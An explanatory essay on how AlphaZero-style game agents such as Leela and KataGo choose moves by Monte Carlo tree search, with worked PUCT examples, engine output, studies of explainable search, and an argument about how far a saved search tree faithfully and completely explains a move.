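# How much of an AlphaZero-style agent's decision its search tree explains

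## How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

An AlphaZero-style agent is a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a tree search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). From a given position, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. The network makes a first guess about which moves are worth exploring and estimates how good each position is. The program then plays the move that the search visited most.

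Anyone who runs an AlphaZero-style agent can save its search tree and read it afterwards, while most neural networks leave no comparable record. But the numbers in the tree come from a network with millions of parameters that researchers only partly understand. The tree therefore explains only part of a decision, and the rest comes from computation inside the network. How much the tree explains depends on how the program works.

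### From AlphaGo to the open engines

AlphaZero's early predecessor, AlphaGo, learned from 30 million positions from human expert games, improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go professionals, four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games and started from random play (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaZero then extended the design to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described it in a preprint, and the journal version followed in 2018. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

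DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders mostly study two open-source descendants. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a volunteer project that began in January 2018 to try to reproduce AlphaZero's chess. KataGo is a Go program by David Wu. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas DeepMind's main Go run had used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for several days.

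Leela has kept improving. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) credits a new network design with more than 100 extra Elo points and with tournament wins over Stockfish, the conventional engine that usually finishes first. Elo ratings measure players' strength from their results against each other, and in chess they run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, or an expected score of about 91 percent.

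### One network with two outputs

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy head produces **p**, a probability for each legal move. The value head produces v, a single number that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. A value of +0.2 can mean, for example, that the player wins 60 percent of games and loses 40 percent, or that the player wins 20 percent and draws the rest. Leela's value head removes this ambiguity by giving separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

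Both heads share one body, so they use the same internal representation of the board. In AlphaZero and the original KataGo, that body is a convolutional network, a type first widely used for image recognition. Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and take each of the 64 squares of the chessboard as an input token. BT4, the Leela network examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), has 15 layers and represents each square with 1,024 numbers.

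In chess, AlphaZero's network receives the current board, the seven before it, and information the rules require, such as castling rights and how often the position has repeated. The input includes no hand-coded features for concepts such as pins or passed pawns. The network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets those of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

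A program could stop here and play the move with the highest probability, which is called searchless play. An AlphaZero-style agent instead uses the policy head's probabilities as priors, a starting point for deciding which moves to search.

### One simulation, step by step

The procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) because earlier programs judged a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game, many times, and counting the wins. AlphaZero replaces those random games with a single call to the network.

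The tree starts with only the root, which is the current board position. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the prior P(s,a), a visit count N(s,a) and an average value Q(s,a). Each simulation, which Wu calls a playout, then adds to the tree along a single path.

The program starts at the root and picks a move by the PUCT rule, explained below. It follows that move to the next position and repeats the process until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. At each position, it applies the rule from the viewpoint of the side to move, so the path includes good replies by the opponent as well as good moves by the agent.

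The program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once. It stores the priors for later simulations and uses the value v as the leaf value, the estimate for a position at the edge of the tree. If the new position ends the game, the program scores it by the rules instead of running the network. The score for a checkmate in the tree is therefore exact, while an ordinary leaf value may be wrong. AlphaZero can do this because its programmers gave it the complete rules, unlike the later MuZero, which learns a substitute for them.

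Last, the program passes the value back up the path. At each move along the way it raises the visit count by one and folds the new value into the average:

N ← N + 1, then Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

The sign of v flips at each ply (one move by one player). If a position is worth +0.3 to White, who is to move, it is worth −0.3 to Black, who just moved into it, and +0.3 again to White one ply further up. The update ends the simulation, and the next one starts from the root.

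Q is the average value of all the positions the search has evaluated below a move, including those reached through weak replies. Stockfish and other conventional engines instead use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best option and passes the value of one final position up to the root, so a single badly misjudged position can decide the result. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out across a large subtree. This is a plausible explanation of why MCTS suits a neural network, but they ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

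### The PUCT rule

At each position s on the way down, the program takes the move a with the highest score on this formula:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found so far below the move, from the point of view of the side choosing. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. P(s,a) is the prior from the policy head, and a move with a higher prior gets a larger bonus. N(s) counts the visits to the position and N(s,a) the visits to the move, so a move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it and slowly grows as the search visits other moves. The constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to the averages; in Wu's paper, KataGo uses 1.1. An unvisited move has no average yet, so the program uses a substitute value known as first-play urgency.

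To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 100 visits have passed through a position with three legal moves, and c is 1.1.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | +0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | +0.05 | 0.127 | 0.177 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | +0.02 | 0.183 | 0.203 |

The next visit goes to C, even though it has the lowest average and the lowest prior, because the search has visited it so few times. If the new leaf below C has a value of −0.40, C's average drops to −0.05, its score falls to 0.108, and the following visit goes to A. If the leaf has a value of +0.50 instead, C's average rises to +0.10, its score is 0.258, and C gets the following visit too. A move with a low prior can come to receive most of the visits, but only if its visits keep returning good values, whereas A received many of its 70 visits because of its prior.

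Wu points out that if every move has the same average value, the formula picks the move with the largest P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)). Repeating that choice keeps the visit counts roughly proportional to the priors, so the search returns almost the same distribution over moves as the policy head.

### From the tree to the move

When the search budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits, which is A in the example above. It uses visit counts rather than average values because an average over few visits is unreliable. A move visited only once could have the highest average because its single leaf value was too high. To get many visits, a move needs a strong prior or values that stay high as the search goes deeper, and usually both.

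The amount of search per move varies widely. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In its chess match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million per move. Stockfish searched about 70 million a second. AlphaZero can work with a tree that is small by the standards of computer chess because its priors steer the search away from most legal moves.

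### How the network learns from its own searches

Training starts with random parameters, so the priors and values are uninformative at first. The agent plays games against itself and runs a full search for every move on both sides. In a match, it always plays the move with the most visits at the root, but in training it picks a move at random with probability proportional to the root visit counts. During training it also mixes random noise into the root priors so that the search still tries moves to which the policy head gives low priors. KataGo's mixture is 75% prior and 25% noise.

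Each position from a finished game yields a training example (s, π, z). The symbol π stands for the share of root visits that each move received, and z is the final result from the viewpoint of the player who was to move. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the value head's prediction and the result of the game. The middle term, a cross-entropy summed over the moves, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives the same two targets, the game result and the visit shares, for Leela.

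The loop improves play because a search usually ranks the moves better than the priors it started from. Suppose the policy head gives a move a prior of 10 percent, but the search finds good positions after it and uses 45 percent of its visits there. Training then raises the prior for that move, and for similar moves in similar positions, towards 45 percent. The next search starts from the corrected prior and can use its visits to look further. This works only if the search is long enough. Wu notes that with few playouts the visit counts seldom differ much from the priors, so the policy head has little to learn.

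The value head is harder to train than the policy head, because each game supplies only one result and every position in the game gets that result as its label, regardless of who blundered or when. Its estimates also apply to games between copies of the agent at its current strength. A value of +0.2 is a forecast of how such games end, which may differ from the outcome of perfect play.

KataGo handles the two targets separately. In its main run, it gave only a quarter of the turns a full search, of 600 playouts at first and 1,000 later, and trained only on those turns. It gave the other turns a quick search of 100 to 200 playouts to finish the game sooner. KataGo also subtracts visits that exploration forced on bad moves before it uses the visit counts as a target, so its policy head is not trained to imitate those visits. Monroe and colleagues trained their Leela networks on stored self-play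 games, with the same kinds of target.

AlphaZero's chess network trained on 44 million games in nine hours. It took 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion examples, some of them surely repeats. The agent had run a search of 800 simulations at each position, with its own lines of play, refutations and leaf values. The training example keeps the visit shares at the root and the result of the game, but the update doesn't use the rest of the tree. When a trained agent assigns a move a prior of 0.60, that figure condenses the outcomes of a vast number of earlier searches. The current search tree contains that prior but none of the earlier lines that produced it.

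## What the search tree records and how it is read

A program discards the searches that trained its network, but it can keep the whole search behind its current move. Lc0, the engine that runs Leela's networks, stores the visit counts N, average values Q and priors P that its search uses, according to the *Alphazero Primer* in its documentation. A move that the search has not visited has only a prior.

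A reader can calculate individual leaf values from the saved tree, so they don't need a separate field. A position's first visit adds the network's estimate of that position to the average, and each later visit adds a value from further down the tree. Suppose a position has 10 visits and an average of +0.20, so its values sum to 2.0. If the nine visits that continued to its moves sum to 1.7 from the same player's perspective, the network's own estimate was +0.3. This subtraction works anywhere in a tree that uses plain averages, as AlphaZero's does.

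However, the finished tree doesn't record the order of the visits. It stores only total counts, so it looks the same whether the most-visited move led throughout or overtook a rival near the end. Detecting such a change in the lead requires saving the statistics while the search is running.

### What Leela and KataGo print

Most people who use these engines see very little of the tree. By default, according to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, Leela shows one principal variation (its expected line of best play) with a score, and the statistics for each candidate move are switched off. People who switch them on may still need help. When the forum users jp, zullil and cma6 (2019), in *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation*, tried to make sense of the output, one of them guessed that V stood for visits. A Leela developer who posts as crem replied with an annotated sample line for the move e2e4:

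| Label | Sample figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N | 329 (+4) | Visits so far, plus four that other threads are still processing |
| V | −12.34% | The network's own estimate of the position after the move |
| P | 38.12% | The prior |
| Q | −0.2325 | The average value of everything searched below the move |
| U | 0.2394 | The exploration bonus |
| Q+U | 0.0069 | The PUCT score; the highest one gets the next visit |

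The network's initial evaluation of the position, V, was about −0.12. After more than 300 visits, the average, Q, was −0.23, so the move looked worse after the search.

According to a glossary that Lc0 updated in October 2025, v and q mean different things in the engine's newer search code than in the classic one. The priors also differ from the policy head's raw output, because Lc0 by default flattens that output with a temperature of 1.36 before the search uses it. If the policy head gives three moves 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the search works with roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

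KataGo's analysis engine reports more. According to its documentation, it gives each move's visits, prior, winrate (the estimated chance of winning), expected lead in points and principal variation. It also gives a lower confidence bound, a cautious version of the winrate that drops when there is little evidence. For the whole position, it can report the network's winrate without any search and the network's estimate of that winrate's error. On request, it predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. It can also send partial results every few seconds, which partly makes up for the lost order of visits.

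The same documentation shows the result of a sample 500-visit search. The moves are points on a Go board, so "Q5" is unrelated to the average value Q.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Winrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 0.893 | 495 | 0.867 |
| D4 | 0.022 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Q16 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.939 |
| D16 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.935 |

A configuration file determines whose winrate KataGo prints. In this sample the "lower" bounds all lie above the winrates, which suggests that the figures are the opponent's. If so, KataGo lists Q5 first, despite its having the lowest winrate, because it is the best move and leaves the opponent the smallest chance of winning. Someone who had the output but not the configuration file could easily conclude that Q5 was the worst move.

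The comparison is also uneven, because KataGo's estimate for Q5 rests on 495 visits and its estimates for the three alternatives rest on four visits in total. The bound for D4 is 1.94, which is impossible as a winrate and mostly reflects the small number of visits.

Some of KataGo's figures depart from the simple account of the tree. Each move also has a utility, which combines winrate and score, but the moves in the sample are ordered by visits rather than utility. The engine can give more weight to more certain evaluations. If two orders of moves lead to the same position, the engine can share results between them, and it then counts visits to the position separately from visits through a particular move. If a user has set it to skip moves that are mirror images of others, it copies the statistics across, so a move may have a full set of figures even though the engine never searched it.

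AutoGo, a Go program that people can play online, displays some of this information on the board. Its teacher mode shows the priors, the network's raw value after each of the top moves, or the value after search, one at a time. Players can then look for moves where the network's initial assessment differs from the search result.

### Three moves and eleven visits

An invented example shows how these numbers arise and what a reader can learn from them. A position has three legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.60 and returns a value of +0.10 on every visit. B has a prior of 0.35 and always returns +0.30. C has a prior of 0.05 and would return +0.60. The constant c in the PUCT rule is 1.5. Unvisited moves are given a value of 0, as in AlphaZero according to Lc0's primer, and N(s) counts only the visits that continued to one of the three moves.

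Before the first visit all three scores are zero, and the tie goes to A because it has the highest prior. After that, the rule decides:

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.075 | A |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.742 | 0.106 | B |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.755 | 0.130 | B |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.150 | A |
| 6 | 0.603 | 0.691 | 0.168 | B |
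| 7 | 0.651 | 0.621 | 0.184 | A |
| 8 | 0.576 | 0.647 | 0.198 | B |
| 9 | 0.609 | 0.597 | 0.212 | A |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.225 | B |
| 11 | 0.574 | 0.577 | 0.237 | B |

On the third visit, for example, A has been visited twice, and its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.60 × √2 / 3 = 0.524. B has no average yet, but its bonus of 1.5 × 0.35 × √2 = 0.742 is higher, so the program tries B for the first time.

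After 11 visits the counts are 5, 6 and 0, and the program plays B. The saved tree holds the three priors, the three counts, and averages of +0.10 for A and +0.30 for B. It doesn't hold the table above, which required rerunning the search.

The program's average estimate of the result over all 11 visits is (5 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.30) / 11, or about +0.21, and its estimate for the move it played is +0.30. In a real tree, the reader could also find the program's predicted line of play by following the most visited reply, then the most visited answer to that, and so on.

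The preference for B over A is also easy to trace. The policy head gave A a prior of 0.60 and B a prior of 0.35, but the positions after B scored higher, and by the eleventh visit this had outweighed A's larger bonus. C is the best of the three moves, but the record doesn't show this because C's low prior kept its bonus too small for the search to visit it.

The two leading moves have very different averages but differ by only one visit. A twelfth visit would go to A and tie them at six each, and they would be tied again after 14 and 16 visits. The choice also depends on how visits are counted. If N(s) includes the network's initial evaluation of the root, every bonus is slightly larger, the counts after 11 visits are 6, 5 and 0, and the program plays A. KataGo's sample output seems to use this method, since it shows 500 visits for the root and a total of 499 for the four moves.

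In real engines, the gap in visits can also reflect time management. By default, Leela stops searching moves that cannot catch up with the most-visited move in the time left, and it ends the search early if no move can. A move's count may therefore be low because the engine stopped searching it, and the final gap doesn't show what the counts would have been with more time.

### How big real trees are

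Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second in chess and 40,000 in shogi, so each of its one-minute searches covered about 4.8 million positions in chess and 2.4 million in shogi. A year later, DeepMind (2018) gave the chess speed as 60,000 positions a second. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reported that the match DeepMind published then allowed three hours for the game plus 15 seconds a move. Over a 60-move game, that averages more than three minutes a move, enough to search nearly 12 million positions.

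Nobody reads such a tree in full. A person who spent one second on each of 4.8 million positions, without stopping, would need about 55 days to read the search for one move. Each position also has a prior for every legal move. At 30 moves per position, the figure used in Leela's rough memory estimate, that would be about 144 million priors. For comparison, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that a human grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat.

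Reading more of the tree would not solve the problem either, because the network gives each position at the edge a value but no reason for it. A reader who followed a line to its end might find that the network evaluated White's position at +0.4, and would still have to work out why.

In practice, people prune the search tree before reading it. lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, can draw the tree. By default it stops three levels down, and the user can hide moves that received less than a chosen share of the visits. This cut-off is needed even at that depth, because with 30 legal moves per position the third level alone could hold 27,000 positions. Most engine users go further and keep only the principal variation. In KataGo's sample, the line that begins with Q5 is 11 moves long. Visits decrease along such a line, so its last few moves may be based on very little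 search. KataGo can print the number of visits at each step, so a reader can see where they drop.

### Questions a person might ask

A principal variation does not cover the alternatives, and a beginner may not see why its final position is good. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, tried to extract more information from the tree by starting from the questions people ask about a move. They built commands to answer six of these questions in the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough.

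Three commands query the finished search without changing it. One explains the recommended move, another compares it with an alternative the user names, and the third lets the user move through the tree and ask the same questions at any position. To answer, the tool cuts the tree down to a few relevant moves, usually the principal variation and its closest alternatives, then summarises everything below each of them in terms a player would recognise. In Connect Four, it counts how often the simulated games reached each winning group of four discs and shows which groups become more or less likely if the player chooses a different move. In Breakthrough, it reports how likely each piece is to be captured. It compares moves in sentences that call one reply "probably worse" than another, based on confidence intervals around the averages.

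The other commands change the search. The user can tell the program to search a neglected move more deeply, or to assume a particular reply by the opponent and search again. The program can also stop at an important position and prompt the user for what to do there. These commands are useful, and KataGo offers a simpler version, in which a query can restrict the search to moves the user lists. But each of them produces a new tree. If the program still selects its original move after the extra search, the user has learned something about the move, but less about why the program originally selected it.

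Baier and Kaisers implemented all six but tested none on users, and said that careful user studies would be needed. They also listed questions their tools could not yet answer, including why a search had left a branch largely unexplored and when its preferred move had changed. Two runs of the same search on the same position can also build different trees and reach different decisions, so an explanation drawn from one run may not hold for another.

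### What 22 people made of the explanations

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked 22 people to rate nine types of explanation for a tree search's recommended moves on a scale from 1 to 5. The game was SameGame, a single-player puzzle in which the player clears groups of same-coloured blocks and scores more for larger groups. The researchers ran the search for 20 seconds on each of nine boards and used the results to fill in text templates. The explanations used statistics from the tree, features of the board such as the size of the colour groups, or both. Each of these three kinds came in three scopes: the recommended move alone, the move compared with its alternatives, or the sequence expected to follow. Of the 22 participants, 18 rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI and 17 as novices at the game.

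| Content of the explanation | Understandable | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 3.48 | 2.47 |
| Board features | 4.06 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.70 | 3.50 |

People could follow the statistics well enough but got little from them. Explanations that gave only the recommended move's statistics scored lowest for usefulness, at 2.05. The paper's example consists of a best score of 1481 and the number of times the search had evaluated the move, 3,307,849, which is roughly what a Leela user sees after switching on the move statistics. Explanations that compared the move with its alternatives, using both statistics and board features, scored highest, at 4.00.

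The questionnaire also included a deliberately flawed explanation, which Sironi and colleagues wrote by hand. It gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one, yet it scored 3.45 for usefulness, well above any of the genuine explanations that used statistics alone. They attributed this to information overload, suggesting that the long, detailed text looked complete and distracted people from checking it. Most participants were new to the game, which probably contributed to the high score.

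The study is too small and too loosely controlled to rank the nine types of explanation. Each type appeared on a different board, so a low rating may partly reflect the position. Participants rated how useful an explanation seemed, but the study did not measure whether they played better afterward or could predict the program's moves. This gap is serious because the result for the deceptive text suggests that people's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct.

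### Logic, extra statistics and language models

A program can help keep explanations accurate by checking them against the search tree. LogiEx and a system that An, Baier and colleagues published in 2024 both do this with formal logic. The 2024 system uses computation tree logic, a formal language for claims about branching futures, such as "every path from here reaches the goal" or "some path from here ends in a loss". According to *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026), LogiEx sorts the user's question into a known type, translates it into a logical query and evaluates the query against the search tree. A language model then puts the result into ordinary prose.

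This approach is attractive because the language model doesn't decide what is true. But an expert has to write the question types, logical templates and variables for each problem, and Lu and colleagues complain that even a small change to the problem can mean redoing them. The tree also contains only a sample of the possible futures, so even a correct logical check of "every path" covers only the paths the search tried.

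In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) sought explanations that need no knowledge of the particular game. They worked in Ludii, a system that contains more than 1,400 games. Several of the many additions that programmers have invented to strengthen basic tree search also gather extra statistics. One records how well a move does on average wherever it occurs. Another keeps the best and worst results still possible below each position, so that the program can tell a proven win from a likely one. Kowalski and colleagues used templates to turn these statistics into sentences. In a Breakthrough position, their program reports that the chosen move leads to a proven win in two turns, which is a much better reason to play it than a high average. Leela has a related feature, on by default, that marks a position as decided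 once the search finds a checkmate from it.

The samples from Kowalski and colleagues also show how templates can mislead. In a position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the generated text describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, then calls the position balanced. It gives the chosen move about a 55 percent chance of winning and a rejected move a 100 percent chance. The search ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, which left an average of about 16 for each of the others. The 100 percent figure most likely comes from a handful of simulated games that all ended well, but the template text states it confidently. Kowalski and colleagues present only sample positions, with no test on players, and they themselves find the template prose repetitive and too technical.

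Lu and colleagues dropped the templates and gave the saved tree to a language model, Llama 3.3. The model first identifies the user's question and the part of the tree it concerns. Hand-written rules, with a person involved, then determine whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the relevant position without restarting the search. Finally, the model writes an explanation from the visit counts, values and estimated risks.

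They tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, on ice that sometimes carries it in the wrong direction. The test had 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree. The model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the move it concerned in 15. The rules for deciding whether the tree held enough evidence gave the right result every time. The researchers then checked whether each answer included the facts it needed, such as the agent's chosen move and the risk, and 15 of the 21 answers passed all the checks. They did not evaluate the extra simulations separately.

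Checking whether an answer mentions a fact is a weak test, because an answer can pass it and still contradict itself, as the paper's own sample answer does. Asked why the agent went left, the language model's answer correctly gives that move the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. It then says the agent rejected moving down because of its high risk, 34.1 percent. A few lines later it lists the risk of moving down as 78.4 percent and that of moving left as 58.4 percent. If the first figure were right, down would have been the safer move. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long-winded and for leaving out some of the available moves, but they don't mention the contradiction, and a keyword search would not catch it. The contradiction comes from the language model, since the saved tree can hold only one set of statistics for each move.

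Almost all of this work concerns small games and puzzles, and most of the searches evaluate a position by playing simulated games from it. Few take their leaf values from a neural network. Lu and colleagues' system could use values from a trained network, but they don't report testing this. Baier and Kaisers mention one near exception, a 2020 tool by Lam and colleagues for finding flaws in a deep-learning agent that plans in a strategy game. The trees were only two steps deep, and Lam and colleagues had pruned them heavily.

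Baier and Kaisers can show which four discs are likely to win a game of Connect Four because many of their simulated games reach that win. But in an AlphaZero-style search, such as Leela's or KataGo's, most simulations stop in the middle of the game, where the value head returns a number, so there is no final board on which to count winning groups or surviving pieces. A tool would have to extract such features from the network itself, which Baier and Kaisers left for future work.

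## What it would mean for the tree to explain a move

The claim that a search tree explains a move may mean that the tree records what caused the move (faithfulness), that it leaves out nothing important (completeness), or that a person can follow the reasons in it (intelligibility). A tree can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Calling tree-based approaches "naturally interpretable", as Lu and colleagues do, makes this easy to overlook.

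### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Explanations often have one property without the other. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanation could sound right without describing how the first model had decided. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

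People's judgments of an explanation don't establish that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, surveyed 82 people about their tool for explaining tree searches that plan transport routes, but satisfaction with an explanation is evidence only that it is plausible. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do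 with the model's reasoning.

The search tree can explain a move better because the program uses the tree to choose it, which makes the tree faithful by construction. If another root move had received more visits, the program would have played that move instead. The tree also contains the priors and average values that guided the visits.

Jacovi and Goldberg distrust claims of this kind. They warn with the example of attention, the weights some neural networks use to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. Attention weights also take part in the computation, but the network processes the result further before it produces an output. An AlphaZero-style agent only compares the root visit counts to choose its move, and anyone can repeat that comparison on the saved tree.

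This guarantee covers only the full tree, so a summary of it, such as a principal variation or a generated sentence, needs testing like any other explanation. In training games, where the move is chosen partly at random, the tree determines only the probability of each move.

### Completeness

Suppose two value networks give the same value to every position in a tree, one because it recognises exposed kings and the other because it recognises dangerous pawns. With the same priors and settings, searches using either network would build the same tree with the same visit counts. Nobody could tell from the tree which network had been used, so the tree can't contain the reasons for the values. It would still be faithful, since the visit counts select the move in both cases.

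In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions in AlphaZero's internal activations that corresponded to strategic themes in chess, then pushed the activations along them. Pushing along the better-fitting directions helped the policy head solve more puzzles on the corresponding theme. A search tree grown from the altered network would contain different priors but no record of what changed them.

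Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation. Much of a search tree meets this standard because it consists of simple counts and averages, but the priors and leaf values do not.

### Intelligibility

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through its every calculation in a reasonable time. A very large decision tree can still meet this standard, because it classifies each case by a series of simple tests along a single path. In a search tree, the averages at the root depend on all the millions of positions below them, so a person would have to work through them all. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Limiting a search tree's depth in the same way would remove most of the values that went into the averages.

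People seldom want every cause of an event. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning. An answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. Miller adds that showing someone a chain of causes doesn't explain the event, because the person still has to find the relevant difference in the chain. A saved search tree is a very large display of this kind.

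The alternative people have in mind, which philosophers call the foil, is often unstated, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that picking the right one is not trivial. In chess, it is usually the move the reader would have played. One grandmaster who worked with Schut and colleagues wanted to develop a bishop to e3, where AlphaZero played it to g5. Black's pawn could then attack the bishop by advancing to h6, and the bishop would retreat to e3 after all. Comparing the two lines shows the purpose of the detour. With Black's pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same idea loses if the pawn is still on h7.

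That is a good answer to "why g5 rather than e3", and it came from the search. But the tree holds only the moves and their numbers. The explanation that the pawn's advance leaves Black's king vulnerable came from Schut and colleagues.

They also tested whether strong players can learn from such lines. Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same themes. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, or one to five more puzzles out of the 12 to 16 in each round. The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. We should not expect the same gains from ordinary players, who lack the knowledge to work out what the lines leave unexplained.

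The question of why the agent chose one move over another sometimes has no interesting answer, because a choice between nearly equal moves may be arbitrary. For this reason, when Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas behind AlphaZero's choices, they compared only lines that differed clearly in value or visits.

### Two limiting cases

In noughts and crosses, a program can search every line to the end of the game. Take this position, with crosses to move:

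| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | |
| X | X | O |
| | X | |

There are three legal moves and two replies to each. If a third move is needed to fill the board, it is forced, so the whole tree fits in a small table:

| Crosses play | Noughts reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | Bottom left | Draw |
| Top right | Bottom right | Crosses win |
| Bottom left | Top right | Noughts win |
| Bottom left | Bottom right | Crosses win |
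| Bottom right | Top right | Noughts win |
| Bottom right | Bottom left | Draw |

Crosses should play top right, because after either of the other moves noughts can complete the top row. The rules score every leaf, so the values need no further explanation. The tree is faithful, complete and easy to follow. The full search from an empty board covers 255,168 possible games, too many for anyone to read through, but it is just as complete. A single winning reply is still enough to show why a move loses.

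At the other extreme, imagine a value network that always gives the exact result of a position under perfect play. The program would need to look only one ply ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best value. With 30 legal moves, the tree would have 31 positions including the root, and anyone could check the choice quickly. But the tree would contain no reason for the move except that the resulting position scored highest. Chess programs already do something similar in simple endgames, where they can look up exact results in a database.

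A small, readable tree may explain very little of a move. AlphaZero-style agents fall between the extremes of a tree that explains the whole decision and one that explains almost none of it. A better value network moves them towards the second extreme, because more of what determines the move is learned before the search begins.

### When a leaf score has parts

A tree that stops in the middle of a game need not end in unexplained numbers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation function that its programmers had designed by hand, and so did Stockfish until it adopted a neural network in 2020. These functions add up terms for features such as material and king safety. In an invented example, measured in pawns from White's side, the positions at the end of two lines might score as follows:

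| Term | After move A | After move B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Passed pawns | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Mobility | +0.15 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| King safety | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Total | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The engine scores A above B because an extra pawn and a stronger passed pawn outweigh the danger to White's king. A reader who disagrees can dispute the penalty for the exposed king in A. If it should be more than 1.20, B is the better move. A value network would give the reader only the two totals.

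One can object that nobody could follow these sums in bulk either. The Stockfish version that AlphaZero played in 2017 had a hand-written evaluation and searched about 4.2 billion positions a minute, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero. Lipton argues more generally that long lists of rules and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that heavily engineered features are hard to interpret individually. A term such as king safety may combine many smaller rules.

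The objection shows that the full explanation is hard to understand, but not that it is incomplete. A person who can't read billions of sums can still examine the few that matter to a question, and each one has named parts. Examining more leaves scored by a value network only gives more totals without named parts. Hand-written terms explain more than a single number does, though their explanation also ends eventually. If programmers chose a penalty of 0.90 over 0.70 because the engine won more test games with it, that result is the only reason available for the choice.

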